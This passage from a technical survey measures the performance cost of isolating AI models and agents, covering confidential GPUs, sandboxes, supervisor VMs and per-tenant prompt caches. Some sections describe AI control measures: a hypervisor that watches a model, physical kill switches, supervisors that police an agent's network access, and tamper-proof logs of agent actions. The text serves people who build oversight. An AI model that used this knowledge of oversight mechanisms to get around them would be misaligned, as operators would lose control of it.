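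Restoring a KV cache is a more direct test. A server short of GPU memory can move the cache for an earlier conversation to CPU memory and copy it back when the user returns. In Yin and Wang's test with a small Qwen model, each request restored about 1.1 GiB. The first token took 405 milliseconds without GPU-CC and 935 with it, an increase of 131%. Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling cut the time with GPU-CC to 413 milliseconds, 2% more than without GPU-CC.

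That recovery is surprisingly complete. At the speeds measured for large copies, moving 1.1 GiB should take about 84 milliseconds longer with GPU-CC, but the final difference was 8 milliseconds. Part of the copy may have overlapped with other work, or the server may have moved less than the nominal 1.1 GiB. A repeat of the test should record how much data the server moves.

Moving less data can also help. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM's default policy copied 2.3 GiB of cache to the CPU. When Yin and Wang limited this to data that requests had used at least twice, the amount fell to 2.3 MB and the time to the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

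Sometimes it's faster to discard the cache and process the prompt again. Park and Thans found that swapping the cache to the CPU could make a request take up to 50% longer than recomputing the cache. They also report an overhead above 150% when part of the model stays in CPU memory. That figure must mean extra time, which is equivalent to a throughput loss of more than 60%.

### Models on protected processors

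A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 on Intel processors under both SGX and TDX. On one processor, SGX's overhead relative to a bare machine was about 5–6%, compared with 5.51–10.68% for TDX. SGX avoids the overhead of virtualization, but programs are harder to adapt to it.

Their 4–8% loss for one H100 isn't directly comparable, despite looking similar, because the GPU's baseline was an ordinary virtual machine and the confidential VM used with the GPU ran on an AMD processor.

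The overhead rose to 12–24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX when a model needed two processors. Data sent between the processors must be encrypted, and neither technology reliably placed data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. Even on one processor, a setting that divides memory into smaller zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so Chrapek and colleagues turned it off.

The study also estimated the cost per million tokens from cloud rental prices. For the 7-billion-parameter model with one request at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine. The GPU is much faster, but a single request leaves most of it idle. With 128 requests at a time, the two cost about the same. Longer prompts also lowered the GPU's cost relative to the TDX machine. The comparison used 2025 prices and a model that fits in one processor's memory. The break-even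 point could be different at current prices.

A complete document-search system, with its database and ranking models inside TDX, had an overhead of 6–7%. The second agent in the running example does similar work, searching confidential documents with a small ranking model. Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding for the study, but Chrapek and colleagues describe the faults in TDX's memory placement at length.

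### Confidential partitions of a GPU server

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode doesn't divide the eight GPUs in a Hopper server, so a customer who needs only two leaves six idle. Blackwell allows smaller confidential partitions.

Yin and Wang tested such partitions on an eight-GPU B300 server. Its management software, Fabric Manager, offered partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and took 10–20 seconds to turn a partition on or off. Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. The fixed sizes still leave some GPUs unused, because a model that needs three has to take four.

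Yin and Wang confirmed that four-GPU partitions started correctly but did not run a GPU workload on them, and a fault in Fabric Manager stopped their test of all eight GPUs. They also didn't compare the speed of connections inside a partition with GPU-CC on and off. The eight-GPU results from Confidential.ai and Tinfoil partly make up for these missing tests, but in both cases one customer had the whole server.

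Customers can check much of their partition through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of its identity and loaded software. The report covers the confidential VM and the GPUs. Attestation usually happens once at start-up, so it adds no overhead to later requests, but some systems also run checks on each request. *OpenPcc* (2026), which adds verifiable logs and a secure connection between the user and the model, reports that its own per-request work takes a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spends running the model. This is in addition to the overhead of TDX and GPU-CC.

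Attestation doesn't yet cover Fabric Manager, its settings or the routing tables in the switches between the GPUs. The host controls all three, so a customer has to trust it to connect the right GPUs. Encryption should limit what a wrong route could reveal. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest. A customer who rents a single GPU doesn't depend on these switches.

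## Virtual machines and user-space kernels for code that agents run

Agents also run unchecked code on ordinary processors, including shell commands, package installers and test suites. A service can confine this code in a container, in a microVM, or behind a user-space kernel, which does much of an operating-system kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. Arithmetic runs at nearly full speed in all three, but a user-space kernel can noticeably slow system calls and file access. For most agents, though, preparing the software and holding memory while they wait add more overhead than the isolation itself.

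### A session in a sandbox

The bug-fixing agent from the running example works through these steps:

1. The service starts a sandbox from an image, a stored set of files with the code to be fixed and the software it needs.
2. The agent installs any packages the image lacks.
3. It edits a file or runs a command, and the sandbox returns the output.
4. The sandbox waits while the remote model reads the output and chooses the next command. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent finishes.
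5. The service saves the changes, or a copy of the sandbox's whole disk and memory, and deletes the sandbox.

The harness, the program that carries messages between the model and the tools, can run inside or outside the sandbox. *Tide* (2026) describes cloud platforms that put the harness, files and tools in one microVM and leave only the model outside. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service for training coding agents that keeps the harness outside and sends each command to the sandbox over the network.

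Delivering a command to a sandbox also takes time. In a running Sandman sandbox, a command that did nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 14.3 in agent-sandbox and 203.5 in OpenSandbox, two open-source systems. All three used ordinary containers, so the isolation boundary can't explain the hundredfold difference between the fastest and slowest. Over 100 commands, OpenSandbox would add about 20 seconds and Sandman 0.2.

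### How each boundary handles a system call

Suppose a test reads a file. In a container, the call takes the normal Linux route:

1. The test makes the system call, and the core switches to privileged mode and enters the host's operating-system kernel (the host kernel, for short).
2. The host kernel checks the call against the container's rules, which limit the files and processes it can see.
3. The host kernel reads the file and returns the data.

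gVisor, a user-space kernel from Google, has two main parts, the Sentry and the Gofer. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) outlines how they divide the work:

1. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel can carry it out.
2. The Sentry, which imitates Linux, handles the call. It can answer many calls from its own records.
3. If the test needs a file on the host, the Gofer relays the request to the host kernel.
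4. The Sentry returns the data to the test.

A microVM has a Linux kernel of its own, the guest kernel:

1. The core enters the guest kernel. If the file is already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns the data without involving the host.
2. Otherwise, the guest kernel writes a request for its virtual disk into shared memory and signals the host, which causes a VM exit.
3. A host program such as Firecracker, which imitates a disk and a network card for the guest, reads the data and places it in the guest's memory.
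4. The guest kernel passes the data to the test.

Kata Containers puts an ordinary container inside a lightweight virtual machine of this kind, so operators can keep their container tools.

Containers, gVisor and microVMs all use the processor's page tables and privileged mode to separate programs from the host kernel. Only microVMs need a second set of page tables, which the host controls and the guest cannot change, so even an agent that takes over its guest kernel can reach only the memory assigned to that guest. Containers are separated from each other only by the host kernel's software checks. gVisor's additional layer is also software, although it can use the processor's virtualization features to intercept system calls.

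*Securing Operating Systems* rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because the host still handles some system calls. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox that keeps signed records of what agents do, uses Firecracker as the strongest boundary that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Protecting a job from the host would require a confidential VM.

### Overhead by type of work

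Pure computation crosses none of these boundaries. Containers and gVisor run a program's ordinary instructions directly on the processor. A microVM does too, but its second set of page tables slows address translation. The plain virtual machines that Chrapek and colleagues tested translate addresses the same way, so their overhead of 1.82–5.38% is a reasonable first estimate for tools that use a lot of memory in a microVM.

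System-call overhead depends on how many calls are diverted from their normal path. *Sandlock*, the process-level sandbox, has the host kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders a program may read. A supervisor process handles only decisions that depend on the details of a call, such as the address of a network connection. With fixed rules, the Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

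When the rules named particular hosts, the supervisor had to send every message on the program's behalf. A short network exchange with two sends took 55 microseconds instead of 20, or about 17 microseconds longer per send. If every send adds the same delay, a tool that makes 1,000 sends a second would run 1.7% longer, and one that makes 20,000 would run 35% longer.

gVisor intercepts calls differently, so the 17 microseconds can't be applied to it. But it intercepts every system call instead of a selected few, which makes n much larger for the same program. Yan and colleagues considered gVisor for their service but did not measure its overhead. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most calls at close to normal speed.

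*Sandlock* also reports that Redis in a Docker container reached only 76% of its normal throughput. The loss probably came from the way the test connected its clients to the database, so it isn't a reliable measure of container overhead. Containers' system calls go straight to the host kernel, and in the short network exchange Docker matched the bare machine at 19 microseconds.

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports that gVisor adds an overhead of about 20–40% to sequential file reads, based on a healthcare technology company's fleet of nine agents. Maiti doesn't say how the company measured the overhead or whether it means extra time or lost throughput. A 40% loss of throughput would make reads take 67% longer.

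Maiti considers the slower reads unimportant because the agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. That reasoning fits agents that mostly call remote services, but a coding agent spends much more time on local tools, 39% of the total in the tasks that Choi and colleagues measured. If a quarter of that time went to sequential reads, reads that took 20–40% longer would lengthen the whole task by 2–4%. A build that opens thousands of small files could slow down more, because each file needs its own calls through the Sentry and perhaps the Gofer.

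Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection. A model's answer takes 500–3,000 milliseconds, so this adds at most 1% even if every request opens a new connection. A package installer that opened 200 connections one after another would take 0.4–1 second longer.

Memory matters most when an operator runs many sandboxes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which gives language models a general-purpose computer, each container uses about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. At peak usage, 512 containers need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory on a 2 TB server. MicroVMs would need more, because each guest kernel takes up memory and keeps its own copies of recently used files. When a program finishes, its memory goes back to the guest kernel, and the host can't reuse it unless the guest kernel releases it. If, for illustration,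 this overhead added 100 MB per sandbox, the 512 sandboxes would need about 150 GB.

Isolation can also reduce software compatibility, and engineers then have to spend time on workarounds. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a walkthrough on the gVisor project's own site, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agent programs, the Chrome browser, a model server with GPUs, and Docker inside gVisor. They had to give one group of containers fixed network addresses because Docker's usual name lookup didn't work. Yan and colleagues found that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

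### MicroVMs on a Mac

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they run inside a virtual machine that Docker or a similar product supplies. A developer on a Mac therefore already has much of the overhead of virtualization before switching from containers to microVMs.

*SideKernel* uses Apple's virtualization framework and a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. Each launch starts a new microVM and gives it access to the current folder on the Mac. The microVM disappears afterwards, but the user can save installed packages and settings for the next one. The agent's login details stay on the Mac, where a small server adds them to requests to the model.

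The SideKernel project compared five such sandboxes on 23 everyday actions but did not time the actions. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes supported 19 of them, and the other three supported 12. None of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed on the Mac. A test runner that relies on these notifications would miss the user's edits unless it checked the files at regular intervals, which uses processor time.

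The project's informal survey suggests that set-up bothers developers more than slowness does. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox. Among 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about networking, and four about slowness. The sample was small, and because a third of it worked in security, the share of all developers who use a sandbox is probably lower.

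### From a booted machine to a usable environment

A microVM can start in less than a tenth of a second, but the agent may have to wait several more seconds before the microVM is usable. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container whose image was not yet on the server. The image added three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) to a basic system. Code could use the packages after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer that contained them took 15.0 of those seconds, and starting the container and loading the packages took another 2.1.

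Yan and colleagues happened to get the same median of 17.4 seconds for much larger coding images that the server had to download first. When the image was already on the server, the median fell to 4.1 seconds. The table compares these times with the time taken to start the isolation boundary itself. The times were measured on different machines, so only the large differences are informative.

| What starts | Time | Source |
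|---|---|---|
| Process in Sandlock, one short command | About 6 ms | *Sandlock* |
| New Docker container, same command | About 260 ms | *Sandlock* |
| Small microVM restored from a snapshot | 80 ms | Yan and colleagues |
| Container on a cluster | 1.45–2.46 s | Yan and colleagues |
| Container with a coding image, already on the server | 4.1 s | Yan and colleagues |
| Container with a coding image, downloaded first | 17.4 s | Yan and colleagues |
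| Container with three large packages, downloaded and loaded | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

Adding 80 milliseconds to a 17.4-second wait lengthens it by less than 0.5%, so an operator who wants faster start-up should keep images on the servers before weakening isolation.

*Sandlock* also lists start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but does not test either. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command, which lengthens a 50-millisecond Python call by 10%. Starting a new Docker container for the same call would make it take about six times as long. A service that keeps one container open for the whole session has this delay only once, and later commands can take as little as 2.0 milliseconds, as in Sandman. Sandlock leaves the agent on the host kernel, and its designers recommend a microVM for tenants who might attack each other.

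Services that need sandboxes to start quickly usually restore snapshots, which are copies of a running sandbox's memory. *Aquifer* (2026), which describes a system for storing such snapshots, explains that microVMs depend on them because a new microVM can't share another's virtual processors, network card, disk or address space and needs its own. An operating system, by contrast, can start a new process with little overhead by copying an existing one and sharing its memory.

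Sivaraman and colleagues show that restoring a snapshot also avoids the time spent loading packages. Loading pandas, PyTorch or NLTK from a large shared image took 2.74–7.28 seconds each, or 1.00–2.80 seconds if Python had already compiled them. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29–0.42 seconds.

A single snapshot with every popular package would be slow to restore. In 50 tests with containers, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 32 MB snapshot would take about 0.42 seconds and a 1,000 MB snapshot about 3.4 seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore build a set of small snapshots and choose the best one for each script. Their method cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 and total run time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, compared with existing methods that use the same amount of storage.

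At that rate, a full gigabyte would take about 3.5 seconds, yet the microVM in the table had 1 GiB of memory and started in 0.08 seconds. Most of its memory was probably either empty or left to load when a program first used it. If it was left to load later, part of the start-up time only moves to the agent's first commands.

In 30.8% of the 6,833 recorded sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first turn. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that even a fast microVM must connect to tool servers and attach the agent's files. SpecBox prepares the sandbox while the model is still writing its request, which hides most of the delay.

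Other protections can take longer to set up than the isolation boundary. In Sandman, rules that block outgoing traffic and restrict incoming connections raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

### Thousands of mostly idle sandboxes

Starting many sandboxes at once is much slower than starting one. Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 at once from Sandman, running on 40 servers with 96 virtual processors each. Half were ready in 116 seconds and all in 308, or about 32 a second. CubeSandbox, which can start a single microVM in 0.08 seconds, ran on 42 similar servers. In its most successful run, it delivered 8,943 of the 9,843 sandboxes requested, with a median wait of 33 seconds, over 400 times as long as for a single microVM. The CubeSandbox test ran microVMs inside rented virtual machines, and Yan and colleagues admit that they may have set it up poorly.

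The shared parts of the cluster were often the bottleneck. When the scheduler put up to 65 of 1,000 new containers on one server, 254 of the 1,000 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. Limiting each server to three new containers eliminated these failures and cut the slowest 1% of creation times from 57 seconds or more to about 8 seconds.

Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and in a later expansion it reached 11,858 concurrent sandboxes. The second figure is weak evidence about memory use, because each of those sandboxes had only a tenth of a virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory.

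Normal coding sandboxes used much less than they requested. In sampled traces, they spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. Across 198 sandboxes, average use was 10.5% of the requested processor time and 1.9% of the requested memory. For a sandbox with 8 GiB, 1.9% is about 156 MiB, which is within the 50–200 MB range that *Computer Environments* reports for containers.

Memory requests also leave processors idle. One of Sandman's server types has enough virtual processors for 46 sandboxes with two each, but only enough memory for 21 if each sandbox requests 8 GiB, so more than half of the processors go unused. Requesting 4 GiB instead would roughly double the number of sandboxes that fit, without changing the isolation.

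Keeping sandboxes ready in advance leaves more reserved capacity idle. When Sandman kept some ready for grading the agents' work, the wait for a sandbox fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but total processor time reserved for sandboxes rose to 2.46 times its previous level. The comparison covered only three pairs of training runs and could not show that training became faster overall.

An operator can avoid much of this waste by oversubscribing, which means accepting more sandboxes than the server could support if they all used their full allowance at once. Yan and colleagues don't oversubscribe in Sandman. They separately estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in their training runs.

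Sandboxes account for a much larger share of the cost when the operator pays for a model by the token. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a set of command-line tasks and found that processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. This share is likely to grow as models get cheaper. Among models that solved at least half of an earlier version of these tasks, the lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for those released in November 2025 to $0.11 for those released in July 2026, while rental prices for processors and memory hardly changed.

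The TideSand system sits between the agent and its model, so it knows when a tool is about to run. It handles each request like this:

1. The model's response arrives with a command for the sandbox.
2. TideSand predicts how much processor time the command will need from the sandbox's last few commands.
3. If the server is too busy, TideSand holds the response back. To the agent, this looks like a slow model.
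4. If TideSand had moved the sandbox's memory to disk, it loads the memory again before the command starts.
5. If several commands use far more than expected, it can stop some of them, return their sandboxes to an earlier state and run the commands again later.

Li and colleagues tested TideSand on a server with 56 cores and 112 GiB of memory set aside for sandboxes. If each task reserved eight cores and 16 GB, the server could run only seven at a time. Under such fixed reservations, a set of scientific tasks kept the processors 23% busy on average and never used more than a fifth of the memory. Across six combinations of models and tasks, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour. It had to stop and repeat at most 0.44% of them, and saving states and repeating work took less than 2% of processor time.

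If 3.8 times the throughput means the same work takes 1/3.8 of the server time, the total cost for an agent on GPT-6.1 Sol would fall by 33.5% × (1 − 1/3.8), or about 25%. The same improvement would save Yan and colleagues less than 3%, so their decision to leave capacity idle seems sensible.

TideSand uses containers, but a microVM could replace them if it supported the same operations. *TenonAgent* (2026) oversubscribes memory with both Docker and Firecracker. It deletes idle sandboxes at points where the agent can safely restart, then rebuilds them when needed. All tasks in its tests succeeded even when the sandboxes' combined demand reached 8.6 times the available memory. Agents that keep a server or other program running in the background may have few safe restart points.

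### When a crowded server changes the results

Delays can change what an agent does, as well as how long it takes. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program that takes 10 seconds, and its new version takes 8. If neighbouring sandboxes become busy while the agent tests the new version and slow it by 40%, the test will take 11.2 seconds, and the agent may discard a good change.

Li and colleagues use the term "tool-call fidelity" for protection against this. They count a call as accurate if it takes less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with fixed reservations. At similar throughput, fidelity was 7–44% higher with TideSand than with the simpler methods they tested, including one that accepts new sandboxes whenever the server's measured load is below a limit.

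They also checked the effect on scores in AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms. They replayed the same recorded sessions and scored the same final programs, so only the conditions on the server differed.

| Server policy | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reservations, repeated | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Simple oversubscription | +77% | 278% |

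Slower tools can raise a score on AlgoTune because the score is based on improvements in speed. If another workload on the same machine slows the original algorithm more than the new one, the improvement looks larger than it is.

Li and colleagues report that TideSand reduced the average error by a factor of 19, from 77% to 4%. The 77% is very imprecise, because with 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 278%, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −20% to +180%. The drop in the scores' standard deviation, from 278% to 14%, is stronger evidence. But 14% is still nearly three times the standard deviation with fixed reservations, so TideSand hasn't removed the problem completely. One reason may be that Li and colleagues found no good ready-made way to divide memory bandwidth among sandboxes.

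When agents measure a program's speed, a steady slowdown from stronger isolation does less harm than interference from neighbouring workloads. If gVisor makes every read take 30% longer, it affects the old and new versions of the program about equally, provided both read the same files. Interference from neighbours comes and goes, so it can slow one version more than the other. Operators should therefore accept a few per cent of steady overhead rather than oversubscribe machines carelessly to save money.

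Time limits and network rules can change results too. When Sandman allowed 120 seconds for a sandbox to become ready, including the image download, nine of 280 tasks ended without a verdict. Yan and colleagues also ran 500 known correct fixes under different conditions, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others. Blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict for 11 of those 15.

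## Separate compartments for an agent and the resources it uses

A sandbox separates an agent from the rest of the server, but the agent still needs files, a network connection, passwords and a model. An operator can put these behind a second hardware boundary, so the agent runs in one compartment and the resources it uses sit in another. Every disk read, web request or model call then crosses that boundary. In tests of one such design, agents' tasks took about 7% longer. The increase was small because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a remote model.

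### A web request through two confidential VMs

In *Airlock*, the supervisor's confidential VM controls the network card and the disk and holds the user's passwords and access keys. The agent's VM has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor. When the bug-fixing agent from the running example downloads a package, the request takes this route:

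1. A small process in the agent's VM intercepts the call to open a connection and writes a request into memory that the two VMs share.
2. The agent's VM signals the supervisor's VM.
3. The supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy and opens the real connection from its own network card.
4. If the site requires an access key, the agent sends a placeholder and the supervisor substitutes the real key.
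5. The supervisor writes the reply into the shared memory and signals back.

File requests take a similar route, but Linux in the agent's VM keeps recently used files in memory, so reading one of them again involves no crossing.

Confidential VMs normally exchange data through the host, which requires extra switches and, if the data are secret, encryption. Airlock's modified firmware for Arm CCA lets two VMs share a region of memory that the host can't read, and delivers signals between them directly. Over 50,000 rounds, a signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 through the host. At 10,000 round trips per second of work, using Airlock would reduce n × c in the cost model from 0.385 to 0.099.

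### Sockets and files

The next comparison is with a single confidential VM that holds both the agent and its supervisor, so it measures only the overhead of the second compartment.

| Operation | Effect of the second VM |
|---|---|
| 64-byte message and reply | 12% less time (30.9 µs instead of 35.3) |
| 256 KB message and reply | 118% more time (374.5 µs instead of 171.8) |
| Bulk transfer between agent and supervisor | 51–70% less throughput |
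| File data already in the agent's memory | Within 1% |
| Reads directly from disk | 3–6% less throughput |
| 4 KB writes directly to disk | 14% more time |
| 4 KB writes that each wait until the data are safely on disk | 2.5 times the median time, 35% less throughput |

The loss in bulk transfer speed should matter little for downloads on the test machine. Even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, and the machine's network card can carry only 2.5, so a download would reach the card's limit first. On a server with a much faster card, the link between the two VMs could become the bottleneck.

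The last row is an exception to *Airlock*'s headline figure of less than 15% for file access. Databases often force each change onto the disk before they continue, and each forced write must go to the supervisor and back. A 35% loss in throughput means that each write takes 54% longer on average. This is well below the increase in the median, probably because a few very slow writes took up much of the total time in both set-ups. A test suite that creates a database for every test could slow down noticeably unless it keeps the database in memory.

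### Twelve tasks with and without the second VM

The Airlock evaluation used 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, and ran each one six times in each set-up. Four tasks depended mainly on the disk, four on memory and computation, and four on the network. The agent program, OpenClaw, called the model GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. In the table, local time covers shell commands, file access and the agent program's own processing, and a step is one call to the model.

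| Type of task | Total time, one VM | Total time, two VMs | Local time, one VM | Local time, two VMs | Change in local time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s (−4%) | 15.3 s | 16.5 s (+8%) | +22% |
| Memory | 86.0 s | 95.8 s (+11%) | 14.7 s | 19.6 s (+33%) | +31% |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s (+9%) | 16.5 s | 25.9 s (+57%) | +32% |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s (+7%) | 15.5 s | 20.7 s (+33%) | +28% |

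Model calls took 77% of the total time with one VM and 71% with two, so a 33% increase in local time lengthened the whole task by only 7%.

Much of the difference between the types of task comes from how many steps the model chose to take. With two VMs, the agent happened to take fewer steps in disk-heavy tasks (7.7 instead of 8.7) and more in network-heavy ones (13.3 instead of 11.2). If the number of steps had stayed the same, the extra local time in network-heavy tasks would have been 0.48 × 11.2 = 5.4 seconds, or 5% of the total. The same calculation gives 5% for the other two types. So 5% is a better estimate than the published range of −4% to 11%, provided that the second VM doesn't itself change how many steps an agent takes. It isn't possible to tell from these tests whether it does, because the averages were published without any measure of their spread and the team didn't check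 whether the agents' answers were correct.

The same delay would be proportionally larger with a faster model. If GPT-6.1 Sol had answered in half the time, the 5% would have been about 8%.

The crossings probably explain only part of the slowdown. Both set-ups had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory in total, but with two VMs, the supervisor's VM used one processor and 1 GB, leaving two processors and 2 GB for the agent. This loss is part of s in the cost model. In disk-heavy tasks, local tool calls took no longer with two VMs, but local time per step rose by 22%, so file access can't have been the main cause.

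In network-heavy tasks, each local tool call took 0.45 seconds longer. *Airlock* suggests that slower bulk transfers may have contributed, but at the measured speeds a call would have to move more than 300 MB to take that much longer. Running the agent with two processors in both set-ups would show how much of the slowdown comes from the smaller share of the hardware.

That share also affects how many agents fit on a server. If every agent with two dedicated cores needs a third core for its supervisor, the server holds one-third fewer agents, and the supervisors' cores are idle much of the time. *Airlock* proposes moving the supervisor's work to a network card with its own processors, which would free those cores, but this version hasn't been built.

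### Records kept outside the machine

The supervisor can also send a log of the agent's actions to a remote service that never deletes or changes an entry. This increased the average task time by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds.

Nearly all of the delay comes from network connections. Before opening each new encrypted web connection, the supervisor waits an average of 259 milliseconds for the remote service to confirm the record. With 14.6 such connections per task, the wait adds up to 3.8 seconds, almost as much as the second VM adds. File accesses don't wait for confirmation. Recording them took about 0.07 seconds per task, and only 0.16 seconds in a run with 236,000 file requests.

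Most of the connections were for calls to the model. If the agent kept one connection open for all of its 10 or so model calls, it could avoid more than 2 seconds of waiting. The log would then hold one record for the whole series.

### A development board in place of a server

No processor with Arm's CCA hardware was on sale when the team ran these tests, so they used software that imitates CCA on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board. The board lacks the circuits that check who owns each piece of memory, so the results leave out any time those checks take. The board also sends every network and disk interrupt through the host, which adds overhead that newer hardware can avoid. The team expects a lower overhead on real CCA processors. That is plausible, but these two differences affect the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

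The board is a particularly poor guide to the overhead of disk encryption. Adding a protected file system cut large reads from 112 to 14 MB per second in the set-up with one VM, because the board's processor has no instructions for encryption. Adding the second VM changed read speeds by just a few per cent more. Current Arm server cores have these instructions and should encrypt much faster.

### The model in its own compartment

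*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) also isolates the model. The design is for phones and other personal devices, where one company may supply the agent, another the model and a third the applications the agent uses. Each part runs in its own confidential VM, and the parts exchange messages through protected shared memory. Four of the researchers also worked on Airlock, and the two projects used nearly the same board, so their results aren't independent.

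Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models running on the board's processor. They compared their design with two ordinary VMs and with two ordinary processes. The table gives the median time per query over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Processes | Ordinary VMs | Confidential VMs | Extra time over processes | Extra time over VMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
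| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 96.3 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 284.9 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 169.0 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 473.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The paper summarizes these results as overheads of less than 5.15% compared with processes and less than 2.53% compared with ordinary VMs. For the trip planner with Llama, it gives an overhead of 4.08% over processes, but the times it reports imply 4.9%. The 5.15% limit also depends on an unexplained 1.3 seconds that the chatbot with GPT-2 spent outside the model in the test with processes. The model's computation alone took 6.6% longer than in an ordinary process, but the extra 1.3 seconds in the baseline made the increase in total time smaller.

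All these percentages are small partly because the models were slow. The fastest answer took more than a minute and a half. In three of the four tests of the confidential VMs, everything except the model's computation took 0.01–0.03 seconds. If exchanging messages takes 0.03 seconds, it adds 0.03% to a 98-second answer but 3% to a 1-second answer.

Most of the extra time arose while the model was computing. If the confidential VM slows all computation by the same proportion, a faster processor would leave the percentage unchanged. A fixed delay per query would be much more serious, because it would make up a larger share of the total time as answers got faster. The GPT-2 results suggest a fixed delay. The confidential VMs took 1.96 seconds longer than ordinary VMs for the chatbot and 1.78 seconds longer for the trip planner, although the trip planner's answers took far longer to produce.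 Such a delay would nearly double the time of a 2-second answer. The Llama results fit a proportional slowdown better, because the difference grew from 4.65 seconds for the chatbot to 11.92 seconds for the trip planner. Nine queries per test are too few to decide between the two explanations.

The tests also covered only the exchange between agent and model. The agents called no tools and fetched nothing from the network, so these figures can't be added to Airlock's to predict the overhead of a complete system. A GPU in the model's compartment would speed up its answers but add the overhead of GPU-CC.

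### Separate cores and memory for the supervisor

Airlock's two VMs still share a processor's caches and main memory. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *GUILLOTINE*, propose separate hardware for a model and the hypervisor that watches it, for use with models that could do catastrophic harm. An operator would need:

- one set of cores for the model and another for the hypervisor, each with its own caches and main memory;
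- private connections through which the hypervisor's cores can stop the model's cores and read their memory;
- a small shared memory region for the model's requests to devices;
- a control console with its own wiring, tamper-resistant casings, and switches that physically disconnect power and network cables;
- seven administrators, five of whom must agree before the system relaxes any restriction, and regular inspections of the building.

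Because the model's cores have no connection to the hypervisor's memory, they also don't need hardware support for the second set of page tables that ordinary virtual machines use.

Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that the design would make a model more expensive to run, but they do not estimate by how much. They did not build a prototype or take any measurements.

The GPU is a likely source of overhead because the model's cores can't use it directly, so the hypervisor's cores have to examine and pass on every request. In the core-gapping tests by Castes and Baumann, an empty request to another core took 2.76 microseconds. If each of the 181 GPU submissions in Asad and Grunseid's synthetic step waited that long, the step would take 500 microseconds longer, an increase of 19% over its time without protection. Examining the requests would add more time. A CUDA graph would avoid nearly all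 of the 500-microsecond delay, but the hypervisor would then have a much larger request to examine.

### Separate prompt caches for each tenant

Tenants that share a model server also share its KV cache. With prefix caching, the server can reuse stored results whenever a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, even one from a different tenant. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and looks for matching stored blocks.

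Reusing cached tokens can greatly shorten the wait for a model's first token. In *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 produced its first token in 32.8 milliseconds when the first 2,119 tokens of the prompt were cached, compared with 149.6 milliseconds when none were. But such a difference in timing can also reveal information about another tenant's prompts.

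The simplest remedy is to mark each tenant's blocks with a secret value, so that a prompt can match only blocks from the same tenant. This is a software boundary. Calculating the mark takes almost no time, and the overhead comes from processing the same text again for each tenant.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured the overhead of separate caches with prompts from 500 simulated users. At a load the server could handle, separate caches increased the median time to the first token by 44–46% for a 14-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests arrived per second, its throughput was about 38% lower than with a shared cache.

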